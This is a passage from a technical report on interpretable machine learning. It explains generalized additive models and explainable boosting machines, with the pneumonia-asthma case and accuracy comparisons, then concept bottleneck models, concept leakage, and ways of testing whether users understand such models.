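Suppose the patient's oxygen is instead 90 percent, where the curve has a height of +0.6. The other contributions stay the same, so the total rises by 0.7 to −0.4 and the risk becomes 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 40 percent. A rise of 0.7 in the log-odds always doubles the odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on the rest of the patient's record. If the patient had no recent admissions, which would contribute −0.3, the same drop in oxygen would raise the risk from 11 to 20 percent. The nurse can do the addition in her head, but she needs a table or a calculator to convert the total to a risk.

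This model gives low oxygen the same contribution at every age. If low oxygen is more dangerous for older patients, the curve will show an average of the effects. Developers can deal with this by adding terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The user sees each pairwise term as a heat map, in which colour shows the contribution of every combination of the two values.

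### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians traditionally fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from thousands of very small decision trees.

Take 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom died. The EBM starts by giving everyone a 10 percent risk, or −2.2 in log-odds. It then fits a small tree using only age, and suppose this tree splits the patients at 70. Of the 400 older patients, 70 died when the model expected 40. Of the 600 younger ones, 30 died when it expected 60. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, set out the general formula for the correction, which for a yes-or-no outcome becomes

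correction = Σ(y − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, and p is the current prediction. For the older group this is 30/36, or +0.83, and for the younger group −30/54, or −0.56. The EBM adds only a small fraction of each correction to the age curve. If the fraction is a tenth, the older patients' risk rises to 10.8 percent and the younger patients' falls to 9.5 percent.

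The EBM then moves to the next feature, such as heart rate, and fits a tree to the errors that remain. After the last feature it returns to age, where it may now split the patients at 50 or 85. Each tree makes only a small correction, which prevents whichever feature comes first from absorbing effects that belong to the others. Because every tree uses a single feature, the age trees add up to one curve made of many small steps. The EBM repeats the whole process on random resamples of the patients, averages the curves, and uses the variation between them to compute error bars. If the developer wants pairwise terms, the EBM ranks the possible pairs by how well they would correct the remaining errors and adds the best few.

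### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Its organisers hoped that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care would be cheaper and safer for them. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

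The reason was a rule learned by a less accurate method, which produced if-then rules. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real in the data. Hospitals considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek treatment sooner. Their care was so good that they died less often than other patients, but the features did not record it, so asthma appeared to protect them. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthma patients alive.

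The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, which they could have corrected, for example by removing the asthma feature or training without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and would appear to be at low risk, but nobody could read the networks to check. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

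Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with 46 features and ten pairwise terms on data from 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. Each term had its own plot, so a reader could look through all 56. The plots showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which summarises a talk by Caruana, the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers had no warning. Caruana believes the neural network had learned those patterns as well.

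Some plots revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. The recorded value was 0 in 91 percent of cases, meaning that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. Retirement and the resulting change of health insurance might explain the jump at 67, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out an accident of the data.

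They suggest repairing the asthma term by either removing it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both are easy. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. But no one can work out the correct contribution from the data, because most asthmatic patients received intensive care and there is no record of what would have happened without it. Removing the term treats asthma as irrelevant, which is still too optimistic. Redrawing it requires a doctor to guess how much asthma raises the risk. And if the developer retrains the model without the asthma feature, wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect.

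Test accuracy can't show whether a repair is right, because the test patients received the same special care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model scores well on test data because it predicts the patterns this care produces. He considers it a good model for a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict outcomes under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

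The repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. Doctors knew that asthma should not make pneumonia safer, but they would probably have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations. Still, the original warning came from a readable model that the researchers had trained alongside the neural networks. A team that prefers a black box could also train a readable model to look for problems in its data, though it couldn't be sure that both models had learned the same patterns.

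### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Caruana and colleagues' results support Rudin's claim. They compared the GAMs with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset about readmission within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
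| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GAM with pairwise terms was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied with boosted trees on the second. Its AUC on the pneumonia data fell by about 0.01 when the researchers used the age bands and other ranges that medical experts had chosen for logistic regression, instead of letting the model fit its own curves.

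Recent comparisons are less favourable to plain GAMs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares a GAM with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on 24 public datasets. XGBoost beat the GAM on 12 of the 14 datasets with a numerical outcome, but on only five of the ten with a categorical outcome.

Interactions between features explain much of this difference. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several models on bicycle rental data. People rent bicycles at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off, so a single curve for the hour can't fit both. An EBM without pairwise terms had a typical error of about 100 rentals, and adding those terms reduced it to 49. A more complicated model helped little on the paper's diabetes dataset, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 and the EBM with pairwise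 terms had an AUC of 0.831.

A GAM's accuracy also depends on how developers fit its curves. In Salvadé and Hillel's tests, the mean squared error for predicting the strength of concrete was 28 for an EBM, 52 for a GAM built from neural networks, and 113 for both linear regression and a GAM built from splines. The spline GAM performed almost identically to linear regression on all six numerical datasets, which suggests that the software had left the curves nearly straight. A poor result for one program is therefore weak evidence against GAMs in general.

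All three 2026 papers propose a new model and run their own comparisons, and the two that include XGBoost did not tune its settings. They also use fixed datasets, so they can't measure improvements like those Rudin's team made by reading its models and correcting the data. Her claim seems to hold for many classification tasks, including the medical ones above, but it is too optimistic for plain GAMs when the outcome is a number that depends on strong interactions between features. Pairwise terms can recover much of the lost accuracy, but they make the model harder to read. To see how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model, a team can train both kinds on its own data, which is roughly what Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

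### When a readable curve misleads

A shape function describes exactly what the model does with a feature. Users go wrong when they take it as a description of the disease or the market. This mistake is easy to make with Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, which had more than 4,000 terms, so users would normally see only the largest contributions for each patient. For one patient with a 93 percent risk, the top four were the number of inpatient stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six months and in the last three months, which contributed 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21. These features count many of the same stays, so they aren't four separate reasons for the patient's risk. The model could have given more weight to one and less to the others without changing most predictions very much.

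This problem, known as concurvity, occurs when other features' curves can together imitate the curve of one feature. In an example from *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025), the outcome depends directly on three features, X1, X5 and X6, but X5 is the square of X3 plus a little noise. A GAM that used the correct three features had an average error of 0.528, and one that used X3 instead of X5 had an error of 0.539, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. A user of the second model would see a curve for X3 and none for X5, and might conclude that X5 was irrelevant. An EBM's error bars would not reveal the problem, because they come from resampling the cases with the same list of features.

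Some developers train the model with a penalty for correlation between the curves. Zhang and colleagues show that the curves can become less correlated but still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. If two features are identical, training with the penalty selects one of them arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several accurate models to compare. A single model may be enough if users only need to predict its decisions, but it is a risky basis for conclusions about the world.

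Even questions about the model alone can be difficult to answer. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses how much computation various explanations of a GAM require. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant's postcode could ever change a decision. It has to look for a combination of the other features that brings the total close enough to the threshold for the postcode to matter. With 30 other yes-or-no features there are about a billion combinations, and under standard assumptions in computer science no method is fast in every case. Some other questions are easy. For example, if each feature has only a few possible values, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision.

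Pairwise terms add to the difficulty. Koike argues that the heat maps from EBMs and similar models are often so jagged that practitioners can't compare them with what they know. His alternative, BAM, restricts each pairwise term to a single hill or hollow. For one passenger on the Titanic, a version with three terms gives

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

which is a 13 percent chance of survival. The large negative number comes from a hollow centred on older passengers in third class. With 15 terms, BAM's typical error on the bicycle data was 66 rentals, between the EBM's 100 without pairwise terms and 49 with them. However, the result depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains ten versions and keeps the one that fits the training data best. Another run might well choose different pairs.

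*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes a different problem with heat maps. In a GAM of the bicycle data, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven heat maps. Moving from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day could lower the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals, depending on the other features. The paper's model, CALM, replaces heat maps with curves that each apply under a simple condition. The hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. On these curves, the same change always lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off. Participants in a small user study read these curves more accurately than heat maps. CALM closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the plain GAM and XGBoost, but an EBM with pairwise terms was more accurate on eight of the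 14 numerical datasets. A curve can also leave out a jump in the prediction, because changing the hour may switch another feature, such as temperature, to a different curve.

Salvadé and Hillel let the developer restrict the shape of the curves before training. They trained a model to predict how Londoners travel, requiring that its curves be smooth and that longer journey times and higher costs make a form of transport less attractive. The model's error score rose only from 0.673 to 0.676. The curve for cycling time had conflicted with theories of travel behaviour, but now agreed with them. Such requirements make sense when the developer is sure of the direction of an effect. But if the pneumonia researchers had required asthma to raise the risk before they trained their first model, they would have seen nothing in its plot to make them suspect the data.

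## Building a concept model for images and text

A generalized additive model needs a table whose columns people can understand. For photographs and text, developers can instead use a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first detects named concepts in the input and then predicts the label from them.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a name to the older idea of predicting through human-understandable concepts. In 2009, researchers had built systems that recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues tested whether modern networks could use concepts in this way without losing that accuracy.

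### An encoder and a predictor

A CBM consists of two functions. The encoder g takes the input x and produces a value for each concept, and the predictor f turns those values into a label:

y = f(g(x))

The encoder is usually a large neural network that nobody can read. The predictor is often a weighted sum, which a user can follow as they would the hospital score. A CBM therefore shows how the label follows from the concepts, but not how the model found the concepts in the image.

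To convert an existing network into a CBM, a developer resizes one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, then trains the network with an added penalty for wrong concept values. This requires training images labeled with both the concepts and the answer. The concept layer is called a bottleneck because all the information used to predict the answer must pass through it. Some other networks predict concepts alongside the answer rather than using them to predict it, so editing a concept in those networks doesn't change the answer.

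Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was sorting 11,788 bird photographs from the CUB dataset into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as black wings.

The same structure works for text. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a CBM that classifies emails as fraudulent or legitimate from six concepts, including time pressure and a request for a reply. A fixed neural network converts the email into numbers, a separate classifier detects each concept, and a logistic regression combines the results. The model classified 92.3 percent of test emails correctly. A second model with the same structure, which distinguishes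 two species of sparrow, classified 81.4 percent of test photographs correctly. The researchers built both for trials with users, described later in this report.

### Correcting a missed striped chest

Bogani and colleagues illustrate how a user can correct a CBM, using the example of a bird whose striped chest the model has missed. The version below uses three of their six sparrow concepts, with invented numbers. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, and a positive total means the model favours that species over Le Conte's sparrow.

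| Concept | Encoder's value | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 3 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| White throat | 0.9 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −0.9 | +1.8 |

A total of −0.9 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.9), or 29 percent, for the Savannah sparrow, so the model predicts Le Conte's. The user sees the stripes in the photograph and changes the value for "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1, which is called an intervention. The software recalculates f with the new value, without examining the image again. The probability rises to 86 percent, and the model now correctly predicts the Savannah sparrow.

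The user did not need to know what a Savannah sparrow looks like. Interventions are most useful in cases like this, where the concepts are easier to recognise than the label. But the correction applies to one photograph and leaves the encoder unchanged, so the model may miss the stripes on the next one. It also does not change the other concepts, even those that usually occur with a striped chest. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that models these correlations.

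An intervention does not show what causes an outcome, just as the points for living alone did not in the hospital score. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting the model's value for a swollen knee could make its arthritis diagnosis more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not cure the disease.

They simulated interventions by copying true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 3. On the bird task they corrected related concepts together, since someone who can see a wing can name its colour without being asked about each possible colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several randomly chosen groups of concepts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes methods for choosing which concepts to ask about. Copying true values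 assumes that users identify every concept correctly, but a real user might mistake a shadow for a stripe and turn a correct label into a wrong one.

### Three ways to train the two functions

In independent training, the developer trains g to predict concepts from images and separately trains f to predict labels from the true concept values. In sequential training, the developer trains g first and then trains f on the values that g produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

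(error in the label) + λ × (error in the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at zero, the result is an ordinary black box with a narrow layer in the middle.

Independent training risks a mismatch between training and use. The sparrow predictor would be trained only on concept values of 0 and 1, but the encoder gives it values such as 0.3. It also can't learn that the encoder is bad at detecting, say, white throats, so it gives that concept full weight. Sequential training lets f adapt to such weaknesses, but when a user corrects a concept that f has learned to discount, f may give the user's reliable value too little weight. With joint training, the encoder can also change the concept values to suit the label, so they may stop matching their names.

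The accuracy figures from Koh and colleagues show what each method gives up:

| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 percent |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 percent |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 percent |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5 percent |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the black box. On the birds, joint training closed most of the gap with the black box. But on both tasks, independently trained models improved most from interventions, which replace a model's predicted concept values with the true ones. In a joint x-ray model trained with λ at only 0.01, interventions slightly increased the error.

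Some of the difference on the bird task arose because the sequential and joint models passed raw scores to f. A raw score can be any number, so no particular value means "yes". To enter a "yes", the researchers used a score higher than 95 percent of those in the training data. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to interventions but misidentified 22.4 percent of the birds. On the x-rays, interventions worked less well when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer who expects users to correct the model has good reason to choose independent training, even if the uncorrected predictions are slightly worse.

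Concepts can also make a model less vulnerable to misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then swapped the scenes for testing. The black box misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the joint CBM misidentified 48.2 percent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to help.

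### Where the concepts come from

Experts can supply the concepts and label the training data, as radiologists did for the x-rays. This suits fields that already have standard concepts, but it takes a lot of work. The sparrow model's encoder needed 28,470 labelled values to learn its six concepts. Koh and colleagues also tried training a black-box model without concepts and then looking for the concepts inside it. On the bird data, this method got 9 percent of concept values wrong, compared with 3 percent for the CBMs.

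**Vision-language models.** A vision-language model such as CLIP converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar lists. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, give the usual formula for a concept's value:

value = E_I(image) · E_T(phrase)

where E_I and E_T convert the image and the phrase, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A developer can ask a language model for phrases that describe each label and use them immediately, without labelling any images. But the value measures similarity, which is not the same as whether the concept is present. The phrases may also be useless for photographs. Among the concepts that language models proposed for skin lesions were "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

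Those two examples come from De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. The researchers, at the Politecnico di Milano and MIT, take their concepts from a black box that has already learned the task. Their method, M-CBM, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the black box's internal numbers a as a longer list h in which most entries are zero:

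h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b and b_E are learned by minimising

(squared difference between a and â) + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The first part keeps enough information to reconstruct a, and the second pushes most entries to zero. Ideally, each remaining entry responds to one recognisable thing.

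The researchers then show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten pictures that strongly activate an entry and ten that do not, and ask it to name the difference without using the name of a label. They merge near-identical names and have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. They then train a new concept layer on these marks, and train a weighted sum of its outputs to predict the label. They do not use h itself as the bottleneck because GPT-4.1's name for an entry is only a guess about what activates it. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a similar procedure to CLIP and uses a language model to score the candidate concepts.

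De Santis and colleagues keep explanations short by limiting how many concepts matter to a prediction. They multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95 percent of the total. In the corrected sparrow example, the contributions are 3.0, 0.9 and 0.6. The top two make up only 87 percent, so the count is three. The researchers adjust the penalty on the weights until the average count is five. Individual predictions can therefore depend on more than five concepts, and concepts outside the count still contribute a little.

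| Images | Black box | M-CBM, five concepts on average | Label-free CBM, five on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7 percent | 73.7 percent | 58.1 percent |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 percent | 72.8 percent | 61.4 percent |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2 percent | 72.2 percent | 62.2 percent |

M-CBM is much more accurate than the label-free CBM, which gets its concepts from a language model, but it is still three to seven percentage points less accurate than the black box. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or about $420 for the 2,648 concepts in the ImageNet model.

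The names are sometimes wrong. The software highlights the part of each image that activates an entry, and GPT-4.1 sometimes seems to have over-interpreted the highlighting. This may explain why several concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone. M-CBM predicts its bird concepts with an AUC of 0.90, but GPT-4.1 also produced the test labels, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4.1. That is weaker evidence than agreement with a dermatologist or a birdwatcher.

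### Checking that a concept means what its name says

Researchers can check the encoder by comparing its values with human labels on new images, but the labels in the CUB bird data have a serious flaw. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings", even those with wings of another color.

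If a branch completely hides a crow's wings, the encoder can only get "black wings" right by recognising the crow from its beak or outline and giving the value that goes with crows. It learns to identify species and report their usual attributes, and the accuracy check counts those answers as correct. An average concept error of about 3 percent on these labels therefore does not establish that the encoder can detect the attributes in the image. The labels also make the second step, predicting species from concepts, artificially easy. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that a predictor given the true concept values identified the species correctly every time.

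Koh and colleagues corrected only parts visible in the photograph in their simulated interventions, but they still called the results optimistic because birds of one species do not all look alike. The x-ray data have separate labels for each image, so they are better evidence that CBMs work.

An experiment by De Santis and colleagues shows how much damage such labels can do. They examined a method that assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species. When they replaced the concepts with random words and retrained the model, it almost matched the black box's accuracy while using an average of only 1.5 "concepts" per prediction. A word that the labels attach to only one species practically identifies that species. When the researchers searched for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell, and the real concepts did slightly better than random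 words when each prediction used only a few.

This random-word test is useful for any CBM because, if meaningless names work as well as real ones, the model's accuracy is no evidence that the names are right. M-CBM passed when it used three to five concepts per prediction, but with ten or more, its accuracy was similar to the accuracy with random words.

Even with good labels, accuracy can overstate how well a model detects concepts when most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose a photograph shows 10 of 100 concepts, and a model marks five as present but is right about only one. With four false detections and nine missed concepts, it still gets 87 of 100 answers correct, yet four of the five concepts in its explanation are wrong. Panousis and Marcos therefore recommend measuring precision, the share of concepts marked as present that really are, which is 20 percent here. They compared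 several kinds of CBM and found that higher accuracy on the label often came with lower precision. A developer can also cover the bird's chest in the photograph and see whether the value for "striped chest" changes.

### How a correct concept can carry hidden information

A concept value can agree with the human label in every case and still mislead the user. Imagine a clinic that refers a patient if an x-ray shows a bone spur, a narrowed joint or both. Four kinds of x-ray are equally common:

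| Bone spur | Narrowed joint | Refer? | Model's value for "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the model detects bone spurs perfectly. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 shows whether the joint is narrow, so a predictor can refer everyone whose value is above 0.25 and always be right, without using the concept "narrowed joint". This is called leakage, because the value carries information about the label beyond the concept it is named for.

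Suppose a doctor examines the second x-ray, sees no bone spur, and changes 0.4 to 0. Her correction is accurate, but the model no longer refers the patient, who needs a referral. If she had left the value alone, she would probably have read 0.4 as moderate uncertainty about a spur.

Parisini and colleagues measure this with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information I(c, y) is the amount of that uncertainty which knowing c removes. Their concepts-task leakage score compares the predicted concept ĉ with the true one:

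CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

In the example, three of four patients need a referral, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. If the doctor knows that there is a spur, the decision is certain, and if she knows that there isn't, the odds are even. Knowing the true concept leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and removes 0.31, or 38 percent of the total. The model's value removes all of the uncertainty, so the leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

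A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉ1, ĉ2)/√(H(ĉ1)H(ĉ2)) − I(c1, c2)/√(H(c1)H(c2)))

Bone spurs and narrowed joints are unrelated in the table, so the second term is 0. If the model's value for "narrowed joint" is always correct, the first term is 0.5/√1.5, and the score is 0.41.

Real models usually leak less than this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task score of 0.05 and an interconcept score of 0.01 for an ordinary CBM, based on one training run. Another model in the comparison scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the label from the image and did not use its concepts, so a low score is reassuring only if the label depends on the concepts.

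Ordinary accuracy scores can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, the model trained with a λ of 0.1 stayed perfect, but the accuracy of the one trained with a λ of 0.01 fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight test settings, models with higher concepts-task scores generally lost more accuracy after such replacements, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is calculated by training extra networks to predict one concept from another's value. It was less reliable and was substantial even for models that could not leak.

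*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure for all the concepts together. The method starts with the concepts least related to the label and gradually adds the rest. At each stage, it trains one classifier on the concepts' true values and another on their predicted values. If the predicted values give better results, they must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another information-based measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data. They found that its stability depends on which classifier estimates the information.

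### Reducing leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor, and to train the two functions independently. In the clinic example, 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0, so the predictor has to use the narrowed joint. However, it can no longer distinguish a doubtful detection from a certain one. Rounding also doesn't fix the problem with the CUB labels, because the encoder can still output "black wings" after recognising a crow.

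In joint training, raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. In the experiments by Parisini and colleagues, values above about 10 tended to harm training. Raw scores leaked more than probabilities because they can hold more hidden information.

Leakage is also more likely when the concepts are insufficient for the prediction task. When the researchers removed many of the concepts from their datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the predictor was a weighted sum but the true rule was more complicated. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, since a weighted sum is the easiest predictor to read but may increase leakage.

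The researchers recommend a test before building the concept bottleneck model. The developer trains several predictors, from simple to complex, on the true concept values. If only the complex ones do well, a weighted sum of the concepts is too simple for the task. If none does well, concepts are missing. If nobody can supply the missing concepts, the researchers conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model.

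Limiting the number of concepts per prediction also helps, as the random-word test suggested. But De Santis and colleagues still found that random words gave much better results than chance, so a short explanation doesn't rule out leakage.

### Should developers always remove it?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, and a model without leakage cannot use anything the list omits.

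He calls leakage benign if the hidden information makes up for the missing concepts and is separate from the part of the model that a user changes in an intervention. To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalises wrong labels when every concept has its true value. The model then has to respond properly to corrections while using other information to fill the gaps.

He tested this on the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the new term, identified 73.3 percent. It predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM and improved further when he corrected its concept predictions. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in the two models, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained CBMs that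 differed only in their random starting point. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions fail. They also answer part of an objection from Parisini and colleagues, who imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which a biopsy concept such as tumour grade does not measure. If the model encodes that information in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the treatment for no medical reason. Keeping the information in separate values would prevent this.

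The doctor still could not check what the model had inferred about the spread of the cancer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a CBM without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That seems wrong for the independently trained bird model. Its 22 values and their weights fully explain each of its predictions, including the many wrong ones, though not the bird's true species. With the more accurate model, the user cannot recalculate the label from the concepts, and similar top-five weights do not show how much the concepts matter compared with the 500 unnamed values.

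Parisini and colleagues also doubt that successful interventions prove a model is readable. They examine concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects one of the lists, but the encoder computes both from the image, so they can contain almost any information from it. These models often respond well to interventions, but in earlier experiments on the bird data, removing up to 90 percent of the concepts hardly affected their accuracy. This suggests that most of their accuracy did not depend on the named concepts.

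Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make interventions less reliable when new images differ from the training data, and that a model may rely on misleading patterns. He discounts the second risk because all neural networks share it. But it matters more in a CBM if users believe that the model's predictions depend only on the listed concepts.

The choice depends on what the user needs. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and an easy way to correct errors is better off with the model that gets 73 percent right. A doctor who has to justify a treatment needs to know everything the recommendation is based on, so the unnamed values are a serious drawback for her. By the definition used here, a model with such values is not strictly a CBM, because its label does not come from concepts alone. If its predictor is a weighted sum, the developer can at least show the total contribution of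 the unnamed values on a separate line.

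## Measuring whether users have the right mental model

People could follow the calculation in a GAM or a concept bottleneck model. To find out whether they do, researchers ask them questions about the model and score their answers. The choice of questions matters because a person can understand one aspect of a model and misunderstand another.

### Four kinds of question

The sample questions below use the hospital's GAM, which has a starting value of −2.2, and the 20 percent threshold for a home visit. A nurse taking the test can see the curves and a table for converting totals to percentages.

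| What the question tests | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | A 70-year-old lives alone, has had no admissions in the past year and has a blood oxygen of 95 percent. Does the model's risk reach the threshold for a visit? | No. −2.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −2.1, which is 11 percent. |
| Predicting the effect of a change | It turns out that this patient had two admissions elsewhere. Does the answer change? | Yes. The contribution of admissions rises from −0.3 to +0.7, and the risk becomes 25 percent. |
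| Saying where the model errs | The model gives a 72-year-old with heart failure and a 30-year-old on dialysis the same risk. Which estimate is more likely to be wrong? | The 30-year-old's, because the hospital had almost no young dialysis patients in its past data. |
| Describing how the model works | How does the model combine age and blood oxygen? | It adds a separate contribution for each, so low oxygen adds the same amount to the total at any age. |

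Predicting the output may require only arithmetic, so a nurse could get every total right without knowing where the model fails. Even without understanding the model, she could score 90 percent by always answering "no" if only one patient in ten reaches the threshold. And if the model is accurate, her own guesses about which patients will come back will often match its output. Researchers can prevent this by balancing the answers and including cases that the model gets wrong.

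A what-if question tests whether the nurse knows the direction and size of an effect, at least near one case. It does not reveal whether she mistakes the effect for a cause, because a nurse who makes that mistake can still predict correctly what the model would do. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an output and says what must change to produce a different one.

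The question about errors comes closest to testing what a nurse needs to know to rely on the model appropriately. But she might have learned the answer by watching the model fail, without looking at a curve, so the test requires a comparison group that has used a black-box model for the same length of time.

Asking participants to describe how a system works in their own words can reveal beliefs the researcher never thought to ask about. However, someone has to decide which statements count as correct, and participants may just repeat phrases from the screen. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish a functional mental model (knowing how to use something) from a structural one (knowing how and why it works). A nurse with only a functional mental model might use a system's score sensibly and still be unable to describe correctly how the system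 works.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the model do the real task, or part of it. For the hospital GAM, researchers might test whether discharge nurses miss fewer patients who need a visit when they can see the curves. This is the most direct test, but it takes up busy experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the model's explanations with those that people write for one another.

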